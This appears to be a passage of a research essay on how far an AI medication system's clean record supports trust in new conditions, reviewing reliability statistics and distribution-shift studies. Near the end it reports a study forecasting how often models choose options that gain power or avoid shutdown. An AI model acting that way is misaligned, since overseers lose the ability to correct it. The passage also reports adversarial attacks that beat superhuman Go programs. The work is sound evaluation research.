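The managers might set aside the dispute about minds and ask how often the system fails. If its failure rate is p per order, the chance of n clean orders is (1 − p)^n, or about exp(−np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. If the true rate were above 3/n, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time, so statisticians say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n. After a million clean orders, the limit is three in a million. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) quotes a calculation of this kind for self-driving cars, which would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they match the average American driver.

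The limit applies to the mixture of orders in the record. If ten of the million orders were strange, the managers have only ten trials of the system in strange conditions. For so few trials 3/n is slightly too high, and the exact limit on the failure rate for strange orders is about 26%, compared with three in a million for orders in general.

The calculation also assumes that somebody notices every failure. If people notice only a share d of them, the rate of noticed failures is pd. The record limits that rate to 3/n, and the limit on the true rate weakens to

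p < 3/(nd).

If the hospitals notice only one serious error in ten, a clean record over a million orders is compatible with a failure rate as high as 30 in a million. The likelihood ratio also shrinks, to exp(ned(q − s)), so the 22,000 in the table becomes 2.7. Pharmacists who quietly correct nine out of ten bad approvals would weaken a record of harm to patients by the same amount. Managers can't estimate d, the share of serious errors noticed, from the record itself, because it omits the unnoticed ones. They would need to plant errors and count how many are caught, or have specialists re-examine a random sample of approvals.

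Even with good logs, it can be hard to decide what counts as a failure. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a monitor that can override a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, the safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary, so an analyst has to reconstruct what the car would otherwise have done. The pharmacist's corrections raise the same problem, since nobody observes what the original dose would have done. Salako and Muhammad also distinguish missed dangers from false alarms, and find that when a log doesn't record which type each failure was, an assessor who tries to use it cautiously can still reach dangerously optimistic conclusions.

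### Where testing runs out

In some industries the required failure rate is so low that no affordable period of testing could demonstrate it. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, discuss the civil aviation requirement of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours. They ask what an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's failure rate should believe after it has run for a time t₀ without failing. Under their model of ignorance, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is

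t₀ / (t₀ + t).

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. After a thousand clean hours, there is an even chance of another thousand, but only a 9% chance of another ten thousand. For an even chance of a billion clean hours, the observer would already need to have seen a billion, which would take about 114,000 years. By the same formula, the managers' million orders would give an even chance of another million without a serious failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that people can quibble about how to represent ignorance, but no plausible alternative would make up a difference of several orders of magnitude.

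An observer who starts with a strong belief that the system is reliable can reach high confidence sooner, but most of that confidence comes from the initial belief. For example, suppose an observer wants to conclude, after a thousand clean hours of testing, that the system has an even chance of running for a million hours without failure. The observer essentially has to believe that before testing begins.

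One source of such a belief that Littlewood and Strigini consider is the developer's history. If a development method has produced n successful systems out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the expected chance that the next system succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give about 92%, and the formula applies only if the new system resembles the old ones. Another source is mathematical proof, but a proof concerns a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini also consider fixing faults as they appear. In tests of a command and control system, nearly twelve times as much testing increased the average time between failures less than fourfold. The most common faults show up first, and the rare ones remain. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once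 in 5,000 years of running.

Littlewood and Strigini's solution is to avoid having to rely on the software to that degree. British nuclear guidelines at the time never let assessors assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, and plants also had separate protective mechanisms. The pharmacist's countersignature is a similar safeguard. If the system makes one dangerous error in 10,000 orders and the pharmacist misses one in a hundred of those, one order in a million harms a patient. This calculation holds only if the pharmacist's misses are independent of the system's errors. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which separately written programs failed together more often than they would by chance, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone.

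Even a short clean record can be strong evidence against a high failure rate. In an example from Strigini (2025), 90% of new airliner models have an accident rate of at most one in ten million flights, and the other 10% have a rate of one in a hundred. A passenger on a newly certified model faces a risk of about one in a thousand, nearly all of it from the bad 10%. But a bad model would have only about a 0.004% chance of completing a thousand flights safely, so after a thousand clean flights the passenger's risk drops to less than two in ten million.

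The doubt in this example is realistic. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini cite the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* as cases where safety assessments made before operation were badly wrong. But the thousand flights remove the doubt only if a bad model is dangerous on ordinary flights. If it crashes only in a certain type of weather, on one in a hundred of those flights, then flights in other weather provide no evidence about whether the model is bad.

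### The lowest confidence an assessor can defend

These calculations depend on what the assessor believed before seeing the record, and few people can justify a complete set of prior beliefs. To use Bayes' theorem in full, the managers would have to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Conservative Bayesian inference requires them to specify much less. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes the method and gives an example.

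An assessor first states an acceptable failure rate, b, which in the example is one in 10,000. The developers aimed for a stricter target, ε, of one in 100,000, and evidence from before the trial makes the assessor 75% confident that they met it. That confidence, θ, is the only prior belief the assessor has to defend. Many sets of more detailed beliefs are compatible with it. The method updates each set on the n clean tests and reports the lowest resulting confidence that the failure rate is acceptable.

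The lowest value comes from placing the beliefs as unhelpfully as the assessor's statement allows. The 75% goes on a failure rate of exactly ε, since a lower rate would make the clean record more probable and so raise confidence. The other 25% goes on a rate just above b, the unacceptable rate that would most easily produce a clean record. The result is

confidence ≈ θ exp(−nε) / [θ exp(−nε) + (1 − θ) exp(−nb)].

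With no tests, the probability is the original 75%. It rises to about 88% after 10,000 clean tests and 98% after 30,000. As with the two views of AI, the record multiplies the odds by exp(n(b − ε)), so how far it moves belief depends only on the difference between the numbers of failures expected under the two hypotheses.

The result depends on whether the 75% is justified. For self-driving cars, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) concludes that evidence from outside the road tests would have to support very strong prior beliefs. It suggests that some of that evidence could come from separate safety subsystems that don't use machine learning and that engineers can verify by conventional methods. A medication system could have a fixed limit on the dose of each drug, which engineers could check without understanding the AI model.

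The method is conservative only relative to a particular claim. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, point out that the most pessimistic beliefs for one claim aren't the most pessimistic for another. The method is also conservative only about the assessor's prior beliefs, so if the statistical model of the tests is wrong, the lowest confidence within that model can still be too high.

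### When clean tests lower confidence

The assumption most likely to be wrong is that the tests are independent. Driving conditions can change suddenly and cause a car to make several mistakes in a row. In the hospital, a shortage would affect thousands of orders at once, and the orders between shortages would all be easy. Ten thousand orders from one shortage are weaker evidence than the same number spread over many shortages, because they may all test the same few substitutions.

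Salako and Zhao allow for this with a model in which each test outcome can depend on the one before it. The outcomes can range from independent to perfectly correlated, where the tests in a run either all fail or all succeed. With perfect correlation, a system with an unacceptable failure rate could have a clean record of any length, as long as the first test succeeded. In practice, this could happen because the test cases are easy, the method of choosing them leaves out the dangerous inputs, or the people checking the results miss the failures.

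Suppose that the assessor in the earlier example gives a 5% chance to positive correlation. Writing this 5% as φ, the lowest defensible confidence becomes approximately

θ exp(−nε) / [θ exp(−nε) + (1 − θ − φ) exp(−nb) + φ(1 − b)].

As n grows, θ exp(−nε) shrinks but the last term in the brackets doesn't. Confidence rises from 75% to a peak of about 90% after 35,000 clean tests, then falls to 75% after roughly 160,000, 43% after 300,000 and below 0.1% after a million. A system that fails once in 100,000 tests should have failed about ten times in a million, so a record with no failures fits the pessimistic explanation, that the tests couldn't reveal failures, far better.

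Even a very small suspicion that test results are correlated can greatly weaken what an assessor can conclude from a clean record. In one of Salako and Zhao's cases, a system passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain the tests are independent, they can be 99% confident that the system fails less than about once in 20,000 uses. If they give positive correlation a prior probability of 0.35%, they can be 99% confident only that it fails less than once in ten uses.

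The declining figure is the lowest confidence compatible with a few stated beliefs, so a sensible manager need not become more afraid of a system every month that it works. The calculation assumes that a good system only just meets its target. A system might instead fail once in a billion orders, in which case a million clean ones are no surprise. But the assessor needs some evidence for that lower failure rate beyond the 75%. Salako and Zhao show that the clean tests can't provide it, because they fit the pessimistic explanation equally well.

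If the system might have no faults at all, ε can be set to zero. The first term then stops shrinking, and confidence in the example levels off at about 94% instead of falling. Salako and Zhao think a faultless system is plausible for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear reactor. They reject the idea for self-driving cars, whose software uses imperfect machine learning for a complex task, and the same reason applies to an AI model that approves medication. Even for the reactor system, more testing will not remove the remaining 6% of doubt, since a faultless system and a test that can't detect faults both produce clean records forever.

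A few failures can help. If a system has two separate early failures and then runs for a very long time without another, the failures rule out perfect correlation and show that the tests can detect a fault. Confidence can eventually approach certainty, though this takes many more successes and requires that the assessor's initial suspicion of correlation was weak enough. A hospital could get a similar benefit at less risk by planting dangerous orders. Managers would learn that the system can handle at least some hard cases if it rejects the orders, or that the checks work if it approves them and the pharmacist objects.

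### Moving to new conditions

The managers want to use a record from ordinary times to support a claim about a shortage. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993 that nobody could predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another, because nobody knew how to measure the stress that an environment put on software. Later work replaces that measurement with a stated degree of belief that the new conditions are no harder than the old.

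*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies conservative Bayesian inference to a self-driving car that has operated in autumn and winter and will now operate in spring and summer. In its numerical example, adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Partly for that reason, the paper assumes an assessor is 90% confident that the car is at least as safe in summer as in winter. The assessor is also 80% confident, for each season separately, that the car fails in no more than one scenario in 10,000. The aim is to support the claim that it fails in no more than one summer scenario in 1,000.

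With 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter ones, the lowest defensible confidence in this claim is 0.844. Adding 1,000 clean winter scenarios raises it to about 0.899. More winter driving can't raise it further, because this ceiling depends on the assessor's prior beliefs and the two failure rates. Winter driving is evidence about summer only if the assessor believes summer is no worse than winter, and winter driving can't test that belief. The 1,000 winter scenarios raised confidence about as much as 120 more summer ones would have.

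In the hospital, the two sides would dispute the 90% figure. Supporters of scaling might accept a similar figure for a shortage, while supporters of a difference in kind would put it much lower. The car also moves to conditions with fewer adverse scenarios, whereas a shortage makes the hospital's orders harder. The method could still represent a shortage, but the old record would then contribute much less.

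Evidence from old conditions can help less than expected, even when the assessor expects the new conditions to be safer. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) considers a self-driving car that has covered 69 million miles in one city without a death. The assessor is 80% confident that it will be safer in a second city. The car still needs significantly more driving in the second city before the assessor can claim with 95% confidence that it is 100 times safer than human drivers there. The paper calls this an apparent paradox, which arises because the assessor has a direct belief about safety in the first city but only the weaker belief that the car will probably be safer in the second.

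A new version of the system is also a change of context. Littlewood and Strigini note that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the possible harm from a bad repair has no upper limit. If the hospital's supplier replaces the AI model halfway through the million orders, the record from the first half is evidence about the new model only to the extent that the managers can justify believing the new model is no worse than the old one.

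### Building confidence in stages

Supporters of gradual deployment can reply that the managers need only enough confidence for the next step, not proof that the system will be safe forever, and that each step will produce evidence for the one after it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) uses this idea to explain how regulators can certify an airliner after perhaps a thousand test flights, even though aircraft of that type may eventually make hundreds of millions of flights.

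Their model starts from a probability p₀ that the software has no dangerous faults. If it does have faults, it fails on each flight with probability f. The chance of surviving n flights is then

p₀ + (1 − p₀)(1 − f)^n.

This never falls below p₀, however large n becomes. Test flights reassure us about the second term, because software that fails often would probably have failed already. They can support confidence in the first six months of service with a small number of aircraft, but not in the whole life of the type. If nothing goes wrong, those six months become evidence for the next six with a larger fleet. Rushby and colleagues offered this as a hypothesis about how certification works in practice, and proposed asking certifiers whether they found it credible and what values of p₀ they would defend.

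Bishop and colleagues calculated how large each step can be. The approach works because a common fault would already have appeared, while a very rare one is unlikely to appear in the next short period. The most dangerous faults lie in between, and the calculation assumes the worst of these. If the next period contains as many uses as the whole record so far, the operator needs to start with an 82% belief that the system has no dangerous faults to be 95% confident that the period will be clean. If the next period is one-fifth as large as the record, a 50% belief is enough. If it is a hundred times as large, the operator needs to start with about 95%, so the record adds almost nothing.

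The hospital can't use the million countersigned orders as its starting record, because the system never worked alone. The managers would have to start with a small trial in which the system approves orders by itself and a pharmacist reviews them afterwards. Suppose it completes 10,000 such orders without a serious failure. If the managers can defend an 82% belief that the system is free of dangerous faults, they could double the total at each step and reach a million orders in seven steps. With a 50% belief, they could increase the total by only a fifth at each step and would need 26 steps. Each step would carry up to a 5% risk of a serious failure, though with the 82% belief the total risk over all the steps would stay below 18%.

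If the number of users grows, a clean record supports confidence for a shorter period, because the same number of future uses takes less time. Bishop and colleagues consider an operator whose record supports confidence in five times as many future uses as past ones. If the fleet stays the same size, one clean year supports confidence for another five. If vehicles join the fleet at a constant rate, it supports confidence for only about another year and a half.

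An AI medication system would have trouble meeting most of the method's conditions. Bishop and colleagues don't expect anyone to be substantially confident that a complex machine-learning system has no dangerous faults. They suggest using a very low failure rate instead of zero, which works for short periods but needs new evidence from other sources as the operation grows. The system must also stay the same, or each change must be shown to improve it. A single serious failure would destroy the confidence the method had built up, although they think this is the right response early in a system's life.

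Koopman and Wagner (2020), in *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, put more weight on what operators learn between steps. They argue that it may be impossible to show before deployment that a self-driving car will be safe enough over its whole life. They would accept deployment when the expected safety is acceptable but uncertain, provided that feedback from use quickly reduces the uncertainty. Under this approach, the managers would review near misses and unusual orders as well as harm to patients, and would be willing to restore the countersignature.

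Bishop and colleagues also require past and future uses to come from the same mixture of conditions. They point out that summer driving is a poor sample for predictions about winter, and that one test vehicle can't cover every region where a fleet will operate. In the hospital, all seven steps might take place while supplies were normal. A national shortage would then reach every ward at once, after the last pharmacist had stopped countersigning. Staged deployment limits the harm from faults that show up occasionally in ordinary use, because only a few patients face them at first. It doesn't protect patients in this way from conditions that first occur when the system is working everywhere, unless managers rehearse those conditions or keep the countersignature for them.

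## Experiments: whether reliability on familiar inputs predicts reliability on unfamiliar ones

On the strict difference-in-kind view, success on familiar tasks carries no information about success on unfamiliar ones. If this is right, the models that score best on familiar inputs should do no better than other models on unfamiliar inputs. Researchers test this by training many models on the same data and scoring each one twice, once on held-back examples that resemble the training data and once on examples from different conditions.

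These experiments compare many models, whereas the hospital managers have one system with a long record. But the managers know from that record how accurate their system is on familiar orders, and the experiments show what people can infer from that accuracy.

### Accuracy on the line

For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models, nearly all of them image classifiers. The models ranged from old statistical methods, such as comparing each picture with its nearest neighbours, to the large neural networks of the time. The unfamiliar inputs included photographs with artificial fog, satellite images from later years and wildlife camera photographs from new places.

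Most models lost accuracy in the new conditions, but when Miller and colleagues plotted each model's accuracy there against its accuracy in the old conditions, the points fell close to a straight line. One test compared accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with accuracy on a second collection that other researchers had built to resemble it. Across 1,060 models, a straight line accounted for 99.7% of the variation in scores on the new photographs. For 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018, it accounted for 98.4%.

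These results contradict the strict difference-in-kind view, at least for image classifiers and these changes in conditions. They also offer its supporters some evidence. Larger models, longer training and more data from the same source moved models along the line but not off it. A neural network did no better in the new conditions than an older method with the same accuracy in the old ones. People, by contrast, scored about the same on the original photographs and the imitations.

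Training on other data sometimes changed the pattern. Models trained on ImageNet, a much larger and more varied photograph collection, and never on CIFAR-10 lost less accuracy between the two sets of small photographs. On the wildlife camera images, models first trained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained only on wildlife pictures. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's greater range of viewpoints may have prepared models for new camera positions. A supporter of scaling can therefore argue that broader training data helps, but a longer record in the same conditions wouldn't provide that breadth.

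Miller and colleagues also offer a simple mathematical model of the line. It uses the probit transform, written Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve and so spreads out accuracies near 100%. Under their assumptions,

Φ⁻¹(accuracy in new conditions) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(accuracy in old conditions).

α is the share of the useful signal that survives the change, and γ is the factor by which the noise grows. The simulation uses α = 0.7 and γ = 1. With those values, a model that is 95% accurate in the old conditions would fall to about 87.5% in the new ones, and one that is 99.9% accurate would fall to about 98.5%.

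Nobody has shown that this formula applies to medication orders, but it shows how much more common errors could be on unfamiliar orders, despite a good record, even if the line held. Suppose the hospital's system makes three serious errors per million familiar orders, the upper limit from a clean record of a million orders. With the same slope of 0.7, it would make about one serious error in 1,300 unfamiliar orders, a rate some 250 times as high. The managers also can't learn the slope from their record, because finding it requires testing several models in the new conditions.

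### Equal scores, different behaviour

The linear relationship disappeared when Miller and colleagues trained models to find tumours in images of breast tissue and tested them on images from a hospital that had supplied no training data. The hospitals stained and scanned their samples differently. Among models that were 95% accurate at the familiar hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. A hospital could not have used these models' records to identify the better ones. Training on altered copies of the images reduced the spread considerably but did not eliminate it.

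D'Amour and colleagues described this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training process is underspecified when many different models would satisfy it equally well. The training data determine how a successful model handles familiar inputs, but not how it handles unfamiliar ones. Its behaviour in new conditions can then depend on small accidents, such as the random numbers the network starts with. The researchers retrained the same networks, changing only those random numbers. The resulting models scored almost the same on ordinary tests but performed differently on stress tests, such as distorted photographs or retinal scans from a type of camera missing from the training data.

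Similarly, the hospital's supplier could have trained two medication systems that would each have approved the million orders without a serious error. One might check every dose against the patient's weight, while the other might have learned which doses doctors usually prescribe. Both would have the same record, but only the first would flag an adult dose on an order for a child.

Underspecification explains how a weakness can stay hidden, and the explanation doesn't depend on bodies or living minds. It affects simple statistical models as well as large networks. It also gives the managers no reason to assume that a model will fail on unfamiliar inputs, since some of the tissue models did well at the new hospital.

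### What an average can hide

Even when models' accuracy on familiar data predicts their accuracy on a whole unfamiliar test set, it may not do so for every group of cases within that set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for groups on which the models that did better on familiar data did worse. They trained 1,800 models to decide whether a chest X-ray showed anything abnormal, then tested them on X-rays from a hospital system that had supplied no training data. The correlation between familiar and unfamiliar accuracy was 0.86 across the whole test set, where 1 is a perfect match, but −0.60 within a group of 55,000 images, about three-quarters of the set.

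The researchers found the groups with an optimization program that repeatedly adjusted its selection of images to make the correlation as low as possible. This search could have produced a meaningless pattern that fitted only the models it used, so they checked the result on other models. Picking images at random left the correlation strongly positive, and picking the images that models most often got wrong brought it close to zero, so choosing hard cases doesn't by itself explain the reversal.

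The amount of data in which they found a reversal varied greatly between test sets:

| Task | Unfamiliar examples | Largest group found with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal chest X-rays | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Toxic online comments | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tumours in tissue, one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Animals in wildlife photographs | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
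| Objects in sketches | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

A model with a better record can do worse on some inputs when it relies on a spurious correlation, a pattern that helps in familiar conditions but fails elsewhere. The wildlife photographs outside the reversed group looked like the training data, with bobcats in the centre of the frame in daylight. Those in the reversed group showed partly hidden bobcats or came from infrared cameras. A model that used daylight as a clue could become more accurate on the familiar pictures and less accurate on those taken at night. On the X-rays, models that improved overall did worse on patients who had certain conditions of the lining of the lungs or an enlarged central chest area.

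According to MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. Choosing a model by its record could therefore have meant picking the wrong one for most of the new patients. But Salaudeen and colleagues chose these groups of patients with hindsight, so their results show that reversals occur in real data but not how often a real change of conditions would consist mainly of such cases.

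*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports experiments in which noisy training data combined with many irrelevant features could also make the correlation negative. Hospital data may well contain both, since some past approvals were probably mistakes and each order includes details, such as the ward's printing format, that are unrelated to whether the dose is safe.

The choice of test conditions may also have made the line look more common than it is. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that most popular test sets leave out the changes that would make spurious correlations harmful. It derives the conditions a change must meet to expose a model's reliance on these correlations, and shows that the line disappears under changes that meet them. It recommends looking for natural events that break old patterns, such as a pandemic. A national drug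 shortage could be such an event, because doctors would stop prescribing the drug and dose combinations a system might have come to rely on.

### Opponents that search for weaknesses

Miller and colleagues assume in their mathematical model that the change in conditions does not depend on the AI model being tested. They point out that the linear relationship can break down when an adversary who knows the AI model chooses the change. Go is a striking example because the best programs had already beaten the strongest human players.

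Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, a Go program. The new program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although human amateurs could beat the new program. The same approach worked against other strong Go programs, and human experts learned to use it without a computer's help. KataGo's training on an enormous number of games against itself had not prepared it for this opponent.

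In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng and colleagues tested whether the programs simply needed training against the new style of play, as a supporter of scaling could argue. They trained programs on positions from the attack and trained them repeatedly against new attackers. They also tried a different type of network. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every defended program.

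These results show that a program can have a very good record against strong opponents and still have a serious weakness, even after attempts to correct it. They don't show that ordinary unfamiliar conditions would often expose such a weakness, because the attackers trained against the program until they found something that worked. Unusual orders caused by a drug shortage aren't chosen because the medication system will misjudge them, but someone trying to obtain opioids could keep changing an order until the system approved it.

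### Planning well and noticing danger

Because the system handles orders efficiently, the managers may also infer that it is competent and would probably notice danger. Zhang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks*, tested a similar inference in language models that plan actions for robots.

In one example, someone tells a robot to put down a knife and mentions that a child is nearby. Leaving the knife on the table completes the task but endangers the child, whereas shutting it in a drawer completes the task safely. The model receives a description of the scene and the available actions, but isn't told which actions are dangerous. A program then checks the model's plan against fixed rules, so the result doesn't depend on another AI model's judgement.

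Zhang and colleagues built 12,279 such tasks and compared 23 models on 1,044 of the harder ones. They scored planning ability as the share of tasks for which a model produced a workable plan, safe or not, and awareness of danger as the share for which its plan avoided the danger, workable or not.

Among 18 open models with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, planning ability ranged from 0.4% to 99.3%, while awareness of danger stayed between 38% and 57%. A tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of about 27 percentage points in planning ability but only 4.5 points in awareness of danger.

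Because a task counts as safely completed only if the plan both works and avoids the danger, the share of safely completed tasks was close to the product of the two scores:

safely completed ≈ planning ability × awareness of danger.

For the smallest Llama model, an open model from Meta, the two scores were 0.5% and 41.4%, which gives about 0.2% of tasks safely completed. For a Llama model more than a hundred times larger, they were 52.5% and 52.0%, which gives about 27%. Most of this increase came from the larger model's ability to make workable plans, so the share of tasks safely completed greatly overstates the improvement in safety. The larger model would also complete far more dangerous plans, because the smallest one hardly ever completed any.

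Three commercial models did better. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting avoided the danger in 81% of tasks, and two Gemini models did so in 72% and 74%. All three write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, but open models that do the same stayed below 57%, as did some other commercial models. Zhang and colleagues can't tell which part of the companies' undisclosed training made the difference. Developers have since released stronger models, so the scores may be out of date. A supporter of scaling can argue that better training closes the gap, though that would mean size alone was not enough.

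This experiment tests the idea that one general competence produces both good plans and safe ones. It doesn't test the difference-in-kind view directly, because it did not compare familiar with unfamiliar tasks. The managers' record would be especially misleading if most of the million orders involved no danger. Processing those orders promptly and accurately would be evidence of something like planning ability, but almost no evidence of awareness of danger.

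Zhang and colleagues also added between 2 and 64 irrelevant actions to the list of things the robot could do. The added actions didn't change what was dangerous, but planning ability fell by 21% and awareness of danger by about 17%. Safely completed tasks fell by about 38%, which the researchers attribute to the two losses combined. A real ward offers many more possible actions than a test task, so modest losses in each ability could add up to a large loss in safety.

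### Inconsistent and systematic errors

How informative a clean record is also depends on the type of error a system makes. If its errors are inconsistent, a system given the same order 100 times might judge it correctly 99 times and wrongly once. A systematic error recurs whenever the same condition does, as when a system always reads micrograms as milligrams.

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *The Hot Mess of AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research fellowship programme. They gave AI models the same task repeatedly and split the error into two parts:

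error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over a model's attempts, and variance is the error that changes from one attempt to the next. A model's incoherence is the share of its error due to variance. Across the tasks and leading models measured, incoherence rose as models spent longer reasoning and acting. Larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones in several experiments, though not in all.

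A model can be more incoherent than another and still make fewer errors. Suppose that in a hundred tasks, a small model makes eight systematic errors and two inconsistent ones, while a larger model makes one of each. The total falls from ten errors to two, but the inconsistent share rises from 20% to 50%.

An ordinary record is good at revealing inconsistent errors because they need no special condition to appear, so familiar orders give them many chances to occur. If such errors occurred once in 100,000 orders on average, and someone would notice them, the chance of a clean record over a million independent orders would be only about 0.005%.

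Even a long record can't reveal a systematic error that appears only under conditions that haven't occurred. If a system misreads every order written in micrograms, the first ward to switch to that unit would see the error on every order. Systematic errors in familiar conditions show up quickly and the supplier can usually correct them, so any that remain after a long clean record are likely to depend on rare or unseen conditions.

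If most errors by advanced systems were inconsistent, a clean record would deserve more trust than the difference-in-kind view allows. But the results on longer tasks limit this argument. A system that approves single drug orders in a few seconds may have a very low rate of inconsistent errors, but hospital managers couldn't assume the same rate if it managed a patient's medication for a month, even if every drug and dose were familiar.

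### Forecasting failures that haven't happened yet

A developer who runs the same test many times can find that a model fails, for example, once in 500 attempts, which a single response can't show. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these small probabilities to predict failures that the original test was too small to reveal.

They start with between 100 and 1,000 queries and estimate, for each query, the probability p that the model's response will show some unwanted behaviour. In many experiments they calculate p directly from the probabilities that the model assigns to words, which takes less computation than generating thousands of responses. They then use only the ten riskiest queries to estimate how the highest risk should grow as the number of queries increases.

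Their method uses a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and other rare maximums. They transform each probability into a score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and assume that for the riskiest queries this score rises in a straight line as the logarithm of the number of queries grows. In practice, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln p for the riskiest query by the same factor.

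For example, suppose the hospital's supplier finds that the riskiest order in a typical hundred has a one in 10,000 chance of a dangerous approval, and the riskiest in a typical thousand has a one in 1,000 chance. Then −ln p has fallen by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it keeps falling by a quarter each time the number of orders grows tenfold, the riskiest order in a million will have about a 5% chance of a dangerous approval. The supplier could make this forecast from a thousand test orders without seeing a single dangerous approval.

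Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts against much larger sets of queries. In one set of experiments, they predicted how likely models were to give harmful information about dangerous chemical or biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes in their main test, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler statistical method were too low 72% of the time.

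They also forecast how often models would choose options that gave them more power or kept them from being shut down. They varied the background instructions that assigned the model a job and a personality. Their forecasts of the highest probability of an unwanted choice were off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, so the model might behave differently in a real job.

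The method assumes that test queries and later queries come from the same mixture of conditions. Jones and colleagues studied changes in the number of queries and left changes in the type of query to later work. They suggest that developers could build a representative test from past queries or a small trial, but they warn that attackers may adapt and that users may put models to new uses.

Repeated sampling could therefore show the managers rare errors on ordinary orders long before a patient is harmed. It could also reveal some systematic errors, if the test includes an order that triggers them. But a thousand orders from ordinary months can't show how the risk will grow in a shortage, since the riskiest shortage orders may follow a different curve. To estimate that risk, the supplier would need to apply the method to orders from an earlier shortage or to realistic ones written for the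 test.

### Predicting behaviour in new conditions

Sometimes people can collect examples from new conditions but don't know the right answers. A hospital might have old shortage orders on file but no reliable judgment of which were safe. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods for predicting from such examples which models will do well, using clues such as how confident a model is or how often it agrees with other models. The comparison covered 1,444 models and 29 unfamiliar datasets, nearly all made up of images.

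Nine of the ten methods worked well on two sets of artificially distorted images, but only four did on a third such set and two on a fourth. None worked well on either of two sets of wildlife-camera photographs from new locations, and only one did on a set of chest X-rays from a group of patients on whom models tended to do badly. The method based on agreement between models ranked them almost perfectly on one of the sets of distorted images, with a correlation of 0.99. Its correlation was −0.64 on images of breast tissue from a new hospital, so it tended to rank worse models above better ones.

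Yu and colleagues suspect that misplaced confidence causes many of these failures. Models trained on one collection of celebrity portraits, in which most of the blond people were women, learned to link blond hair with women and then confidently classified blond men as not blond. A medication system could be equally confident about a dangerous order if it had learned a link that no longer held during the shortage.

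The managers might settle for a system that recognizes strange orders and sends them to a pharmacist. They would have to test that ability separately before relying on it, because a good record doesn't guarantee it either. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 image models and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse among the models with the highest accuracy on familiar ones. Some training techniques that raise accuracy seem to make a model's internal representations of familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap more.

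*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) tests whether measurements of image networks' internal representations of familiar pictures correlate with the networks' accuracy on unfamiliar ones. Researchers can establish such a correlation only under conditions they have tested, so using it elsewhere again assumes that the new conditions resemble the tested ones.

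In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), Huang, Tao and colleagues instead check whether a model is still using a method known to work. In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. Earlier research had identified internal values in a language model that represent whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one. If those values control the answer, the model is using the right method rather than, for instance, guessing from the wording.

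To check a new question, Huang and colleagues copy one of these internal values from the model's run on that question into its runs on several familiar questions. They then see whether the answer to each familiar question changes as the method predicts. If the answers keep changing as expected, they predict that the model's answer to the new question is right.

Changing the currency symbol in the price task lowered the model's accuracy from 96% to 91%. Huang and colleagues measured how well different signals separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The model's own confidence scored 0.79 on familiar questions and 0.63 after the symbol changed. The researchers' internal check fell less, from 0.91 to 0.86, and it did best in eight of the ten changes tested across five tasks. Most of the experiments used one 8-billion-parameter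 model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, so they don't show how well the approach would work on much larger systems.

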